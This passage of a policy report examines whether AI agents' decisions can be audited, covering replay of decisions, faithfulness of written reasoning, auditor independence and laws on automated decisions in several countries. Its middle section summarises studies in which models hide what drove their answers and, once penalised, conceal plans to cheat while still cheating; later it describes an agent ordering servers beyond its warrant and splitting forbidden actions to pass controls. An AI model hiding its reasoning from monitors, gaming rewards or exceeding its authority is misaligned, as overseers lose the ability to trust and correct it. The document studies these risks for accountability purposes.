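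The problem also occurs outside language models. Han trained a simple statistical credit model on 5,808 records of home-equity applications, then retrained it on 7,745. The two versions were almost equally accurate on 1,937 other applications but decided 23 of them differently. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 cutoff for denial, so the old version denied the application and the new one referred it for review. Han reproduced the denial exactly with the old version, but a bank that had kept only the new one could not have done so.

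Consistency is also a poor test of quality. In the last experiment, a small language model gave identical answers and written records every time it assessed 32 real applications. It approved all 32, including 12 that the statistical model had denied.

These experiments used few cases, and several used models much smaller than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to a real bank's agent. Still, the biggest obstacle to replay was a change of model version, which a bank or agency can partly control by running the model itself or getting the vendor to agree to keep old versions available. An examiner cannot rerun a loan officer's decision either, but can question the officer. When software made the decision, replay is one of the few substitutes for that questioning.

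### The verifiability gap

Han calls the shortage of evidence a "verifiability gap" and expresses it as an inequality:

*evidence the organization can still produce ≥ evidence that the agent's authority requires*

If the available evidence is less than the required evidence, the difference is the gap. An organization should not give an agent more authority than the organization can later account for. The required evidence depends on who is checking and what standard that person applies. It also increases with the agent's power, so an agent that approves loans needs better records than one that summarizes applications. The available evidence can shrink over time, particularly when a vendor withdraws a model.

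Han also states the inequality in terms of information theory. A final "yes" or "no" contains at most one bit of information, so the bank's records have to supply everything else an examiner needs to reconstruct how the agents reached it. The more agents summarize each other's work, the more information the records must preserve. Keeping enough data is necessary but not sufficient, because a huge log could contain nothing relevant to the decision.

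The inequality is a principle, not a measured result. Han's experiments tested whether decisions and records could be reproduced, but did not measure how much evidence any agent's authority requires, the gap for a real decision, or whether explanations were accurate.

Han recommends that organizations renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence kept changes materially. GAO took a similar view in 1977, when it called for extra checks after major changes to payment systems. Such a rule is harder to follow with a language model, because the vendor may alter the service without the customer doing anything, whereas an agency usually knew when its own payment system had changed.

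Many organizations could also lose their evidence at once if they depend on the same vendor. Han examined 24.4 million mortgage applications that 4,487 lenders received in six states from 2019 to 2023. In each year, two systems owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies handled between 77.7 and 90 percent of the automated credit decisions. This shows how widely lenders share systems, but not that any lender has been unable to reproduce a decision.

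### Does the agent's written reasoning show what drove it?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An examiner might use this text like a loan officer's explanation in an interview, because the two look similar. To test whether that use is justified, researchers have introduced something that influences a model's answer and checked whether the model mentions it.

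In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, or suggested a wrong answer in the question itself. These cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

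Models that reason at greater length disclose such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint, so an examiner should not trust an explanation merely because it is detailed.

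Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a model could use a hint only by working through several difficult steps, it usually wrote those steps down. That suggests an agent's written reasoning would probably reveal a complicated plan, such as splitting a loan to avoid the committee. A prejudice about a veteran's neighborhood requires no such steps, so it could affect a decision without being written down.

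Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide such plans while still cheating, and the researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. By Google's account, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this run to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes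 in its reasoning. An agency or bank that bought a model with this problem would see fewer admissions of shortcuts and might wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that an agent made a mistake than that it didn't. If the lending agent wrote that the bakery and the catering company had the same owner, then approved the loan without sending it to the committee, the examiner would have good reason to think it had found the connection and misapplied the policy. If it wrote nothing about the owner, the examiner could not conclude that it had missed the connection. An agency that offers an agent's reasoning to show that race played no part in a decision is relying on the fact that the reasoning doesn't mention race, and omissions of this kind were unreliable evidence in these experiments.

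This matters for the letters banks send to rejected applicants. Guda and colleagues point out that federal credit rules require the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". A bank that copied its agent's reasoning into the letter could break that rule without knowing it.

Testing the stated reasons gives better evidence. Han tested the old credit model's denial by changing one of the stated factors at a time. In all three tests, the denial became a referral, as expected if the stated reasons were accurate. That model used only five variables and always gave the same answer to the same data. A similar test on a language model would require many runs of the original version, so the test would need the same records as replay.

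### How independent is the auditor?

The auditors who check these records may use AI themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on three criteria: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's tools share with the agent (such as the same language model), and the grade of the records. For control, an audit gets 0 if the agent's own operators control the auditor and 3 if a regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a single serious weakness can make the whole audit unreliable.

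An AI auditor that shares a model with the agent it checks may miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of faults will get past both. That rises to 5.5 percent if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, and to 10 percent if it is 1, in which case the audit adds nothing. Extra auditors of the same kind help little, because *n* auditors are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand auditors are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

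Some experimental evidence supports this concern. In one cited study, the votes of nine AI judges from seven model families carried only as much information as about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. But those judges were rating text, so the figure may differ for audits.

By the proposal's calculation, an internal audit team that relies on the vendor's logs and uses the same family of model as the agent would find and report 5.9 percent of the faults the agent missed, counting only the kinds of fault the team could detect. This assumes that 90 percent of the AI auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, and that the team reports 60 percent of what it finds. Nobody has measured either figure for a real audit. The proposal's conclusion that the team could not detect an operator's changes to the log does not depend on them.

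The grades are also open to question. The paper acknowledges that a 2 for the auditor's independence and a 2 for the records are not necessarily comparable, and that dividing one of the scales differently would change an audit's overall grade. Inspectors general are hard to place on the independence scale because they work inside the department they audit but have legal protections and rights of access that an ordinary internal team lacks.

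An examiner could still use the three grades to see where an audit is weakest. An OCC examiner who checked the lending agent's files by hand would score 3 for independence from the bank and 3 for sharing no technology with the agent. But if the bank could edit the agent's logs without leaving a trace, the records would score only 1, and so would the examination as a whole. Having an outside party witness the log would raise that grade, but hiring more examiners would not.

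## How could the law settle what software may decide?

Congress could settle many questions about AI agents with a statute, and other governments have written rules it could borrow. Australia often treats a computer's decision as if an official had made it. Germany generally allows full automation only where an official would have no discretion, and Canada requires more human involvement as the stakes rise. Several US states require a person to make particular decisions. A proposal published in June 2026 would allow certain actions only with independent evidence.

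Each design deals differently with the three things federal rules assume about a decision-maker:

| Design | Can hold office | Can give reasons | Can face sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the decision as an official's | The official's office covers the software | The official owes reasons but may not know them | The official is answerable but may have done nothing |
| Automate only where there is no discretion | A law authorizes the system | The rule supplies most of the reason | Not addressed |
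| Match human involvement to impact | A senior official answers for the system | Duties to explain grow with the impact | Ordinary workplace discipline |
| Set conditions for the action | Not addressed | Evidence that the conditions were met replaces them | Blocking the action replaces punishment |
| Require a human | A person still holds it | A person must give them | A person can still face them |

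### Australia: the minister's decision

Section 495A of Australia's *Migration Act 1958* (Federal Register of Legislation, 1958) lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make visa decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. A separate section lets the minister delegate powers to "a person". The program is therefore not a delegate, and the Act avoids the question of whether it could be one.

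Australian statutes contained 46 provisions for computers to make decisions by 2024, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that software needs express statutory authority to make an administrative decision, and that the law must identify, by position, a person who is ultimately responsible.

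Congress could add a similar clause to section 512 of title 38, so that an AI agent's disability rating counted as the Secretary's decision. That would answer the objection that Congress never authorized the delegation. The Secretary would still have to give the veteran reasons for the rating, but the clause would not help anyone find out why the agent chose it.

### A letter without a decision

An Australian tax case shows what can happen without such a clause. In 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. A tax officer typed some details into a computer template and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. In 2016,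 the tax office decided that he still owed nearly all the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges read the tax office's letter as settling the whole debt. Two still ruled against Pintarich because no official had reached a conclusion about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, in their view, a valid decision requires a mental process.

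Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers increasingly make decisions without human thought. He also thought an agency should not be able to disown a letter that anyone would take for its decision.

Under the majority's rule, people cannot rely on a favorable letter if no official thought about it, and an agency might argue that an unfavorable one is not a decision a court can review. A clause like section 495A solves both problems for the systems it covers. It might not have helped Pintarich, because the tax office used the template to write letters, not to decide whether to waive interest.

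### Robodebt

Treating a computer's decision as an official's does not make the decision lawful. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to look for overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not supply payslips, the software could spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

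Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$13,000 over the whole year would give A$500 for every two-week period, including those when she earned nothing, so the government would appear to have overpaid her.

The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). UTS (2026) puts the eventual cost to taxpayers at about A$2 billion. In 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found the scheme unlawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* reports that the commission also called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation.

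The averaging would have been just as wrong if a minister had been legally responsible for every debt notice. Human responsibility does not guarantee sanctions either. Weisenberger (2026) notes in *Robodebt encore?* that nobody was prosecuted.

### Letting software exercise discretion

Australia has since extended the same approach to much harder decisions. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as home care and equipment for about 774,000 people. A bill to cut the scheme's costs became law on August 20, 2026. As introduced, the bill let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computers to pay or reject claims and approve some support plans, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026). The bill also let the minister add other decisions later without a new act of parliament.

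Brennan and colleagues point out that the bill expressly covered programs that exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments or form a "state of mind", which they believe is unprecedented in Australian law. This coverage also appears to remove the obstacle in *Pintarich*, because the statute would recognize a decision that no person had thought about.

Their most serious objection is that the staff who know a case best could not correct the computer's decision. Only the chief executive could replace it with a better one, and would have no duty to consider a request to do so. A similar problem had already arisen in Australia's care for older people, where assessors had to accept the funding level a computer tool produced. The government later allowed corrections, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

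The government replied that computers would handle tasks such as processing claims, with appropriate safeguards and oversight. An amendment described in the Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) requires the chief executive to publish details of some automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Independent reviewers will examine the new law in 2029.

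The Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) adds a more direct protection against another Robodebt. The agency must tell people why it thinks they owe money, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the debt. The simplest answer to the objection would be to let ordinary staff correct a computer's decision, but none of the amendments the government listed does this.

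The visa system uses computers more cautiously. They help decide whether to grant visas, but an officer always makes the decision to refuse one, according to The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*. The department follows this practice although section 495A does not require it.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025) and has since put the attorney-general in charge of developing a framework for federal agencies (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and generally stop agencies from automating discretionary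 judgments (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill.

A narrower duty begins on December 10, 2026, when organizations covered by Australia's federal privacy law will have to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people. The OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) announced guidance on what to include.

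### Germany: no discretion, no official

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment that the courts would respect. Separate rules for tax and social benefits allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

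German law also relaxes some requirements that assume a human author. An automated written decision does not need a signature or an official's name, and the authority can omit its reasons if the circumstances do not call for them. Omitting the reasons is reasonable when anyone can repeat the calculation, but a person who does not know which figures the software used cannot repeat it.

Section 35a's test would clearly allow software to apply the tables that turn a veteran's hearing-test results into a disability percentage. The test may not stop an AI agent from deciding whether military service caused the hearing loss. In German law, an authority has discretion when it may choose between several lawful outcomes. A question about cause can be difficult and still have only one legally correct answer, which a court can check in full. If Congress borrowed the test, it would need to specify whether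 "no discretion" also excludes weighing conflicting evidence.

Robodebt is a good argument against relying on this design alone. Averaging someone's income takes no discretion, and the software did it consistently, but the result was wrong for anyone whose income varied. The IRS software that taxed the Walquists' income twice was also doing arithmetic that takes no discretion.

German law has a partial answer. An authority that uses an automated system must consider relevant facts that a person provides and the system would not detect. Under this rule, the woman in the Robodebt example could have explained that she lost her job halfway through the year, and the authority would have had to consider it. The rule would not protect someone who never opened the letter.

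### Canada: more impact, more human involvement

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. The Treasury Board, which sets management policy for the country's federal government, introduced it in 2019. A June 2025 revision gave agencies a year to make existing systems comply.

Before using a system, an agency completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no effect and are easy to reverse, while Level IV decisions have very serious effects that may be permanent. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

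The immigration department, for example, rated a system for sorting visitor visa applications at Level II. The software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but an officer still checks for other reasons to keep the person out. The software does not refuse applications or recommend refusals.

The directive makes a senior official responsible for each system, and the duties to test it and explain its decisions become stricter at higher levels. OMB's M-25-21, by contrast, has only one high-impact category and does not require a person to make the final decision for that category.

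One weakness of Canada's approach is that the agency that wants the software fills in the questionnaire. Another is that safeguards can offset risk in the scoring. Suppose a system for disability claims scores 55 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the agency reports enough safeguards, the score drops below 50 percent, which is Level II. The agency would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, although a wrongly denied claimant would lose just as much money.

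Canada requires agencies to publish the assessments and to have outside experts review systems above the lowest level, so critics can challenge an implausible score. That may work for a prominent benefits program but less well for an obscure one. An independent body could instead set the level, or the law could rule out full automation for certain denials regardless of the score. The directive is also a government policy, not a statute, so a later government could weaken it without Parliament's approval.

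### Set conditions for the action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes letting an AI agent plan however it likes but giving it no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. A separate control system allows each action only after independent sources confirm that the necessary conditions hold. The paper's own examples are releasing new software and prescribing a controlled drug. For the agent that wanted to order $300,000 of servers using a $250,000 warrant, the process would look like this:

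1. The agent tells the control system what it wants to order. The system gives the order a unique number and lists the evidence it needs, such as the warrant's limit and the available funds.
2. The agent asks the warrant registry and the finance office's system for that evidence. Each signs its answer with a secret key that the agent does not have. The answers include the order number and an expiry time, so the agent cannot forge them or reuse them for another order.
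3. The control system checks that the answers are genuine, current and complete, and applies a fixed rule. Since $300,000 is more than $250,000, it refuses the order.
4. If the order had met every condition, the control system would have placed it or given the agent permission for that order alone. It records each decision in a log that reveals later changes.

This proposal would have prevented the unauthorized order, and an auditor could check the refusal without understanding the agent's reasoning. But it exists only as a demonstration version. Collecting the evidence also takes time, so the proposal would suit large purchases better than small ones.

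It also works better for facts than for judgments. A clinic can confirm that a veteran had a hearing test, but no database can confirm that artillery fire caused the hearing loss. An agency could require a doctor's signed opinion as one of the conditions. But if two doctors disagreed, someone or something would still have to choose between them.

Salfeld-Nebgen argues that institutions have long controlled professionals' actions instead of monitoring their reasoning. That is only partly true of government, because courts also review an agency's reasons.

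An agent could also split a forbidden action into permitted ones, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. Two $150,000 orders would each be within the warrant's limit, so somebody would have to write a rule that counted related orders together, as the bank's policy does for loans.

The proposal also does not settle who is legally responsible. In the prescribing example, some person or institution must hold a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, but the proposal does not make the holder answerable for the agent's choice of drug. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, make the broader point that technical permission to act does not establish who bears legal responsibility. They would register each AI system to at least one identified legal person. For a federal agency, an Australian-style clause could settle responsibility by making the agent's permitted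 actions those of a named official.

### Require a human decision-maker

US states have gone furthest in health insurance. A 2025 Texas law bars the companies that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

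Montana applied the idea to government in a 2025 law that requires a person in a responsible position to review certain AI decisions and recommendations that affect the public. None of these laws controls how a federal agency decides a claim.

However, a person may approve whatever the software proposes, and the humanities grant letters showed that an official's name can prove little. Arizona's law tries to address this by requiring the medical director to exercise independent judgment, but an examiner would need evidence such as review times and reversal rates to tell whether the director had done so. The Texas wording is stricter and could prevent the reviewer from seeing the software's opinion. The reviewer would then be less tempted to defer to the software, but would also lose its help in finding mistakes.

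Requiring a human to decide can also make decisions slower or less accurate. If an AI agent wrongly denied 3 percent of valid claims and human staff wrongly denied 6 percent, having staff decide instead would double the number of wrong denials. Supporters of the requirement can reply that the law could require a person to review only the agent's proposed denials, much as the Medicare Advantage rule does. The reviewer could then catch some of the wrong denials, if the agency had enough staff.

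Congress has considered similar ideas for federal agencies but has not adopted a general rule. The Transparent Automated Governance Act, a 2023 Senate bill, would have had OMB require agencies to tell people when an automated system was used in important decisions. People could then have appealed to a human reviewer who did not depend on the system. The bill would not have banned automated decisions, and it expired when that Congress ended.

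In the current Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on when people can choose a human decision-maker instead of an algorithm. The bill is aimed mainly at businesses. The Healthy Technology Act would instead let an AI system qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs, if state law authorizes it and the Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved the system. This bill comes closer than any of the five designs to letting software hold an office.

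The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, warned in a 2020 statement that agency staff may leave too much to AI systems and miss their mistakes. It considered that risk more tolerable when a system had recently performed much better than the alternatives. The statement does not bind agencies or specify which decisions they must reserve for people.

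Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.
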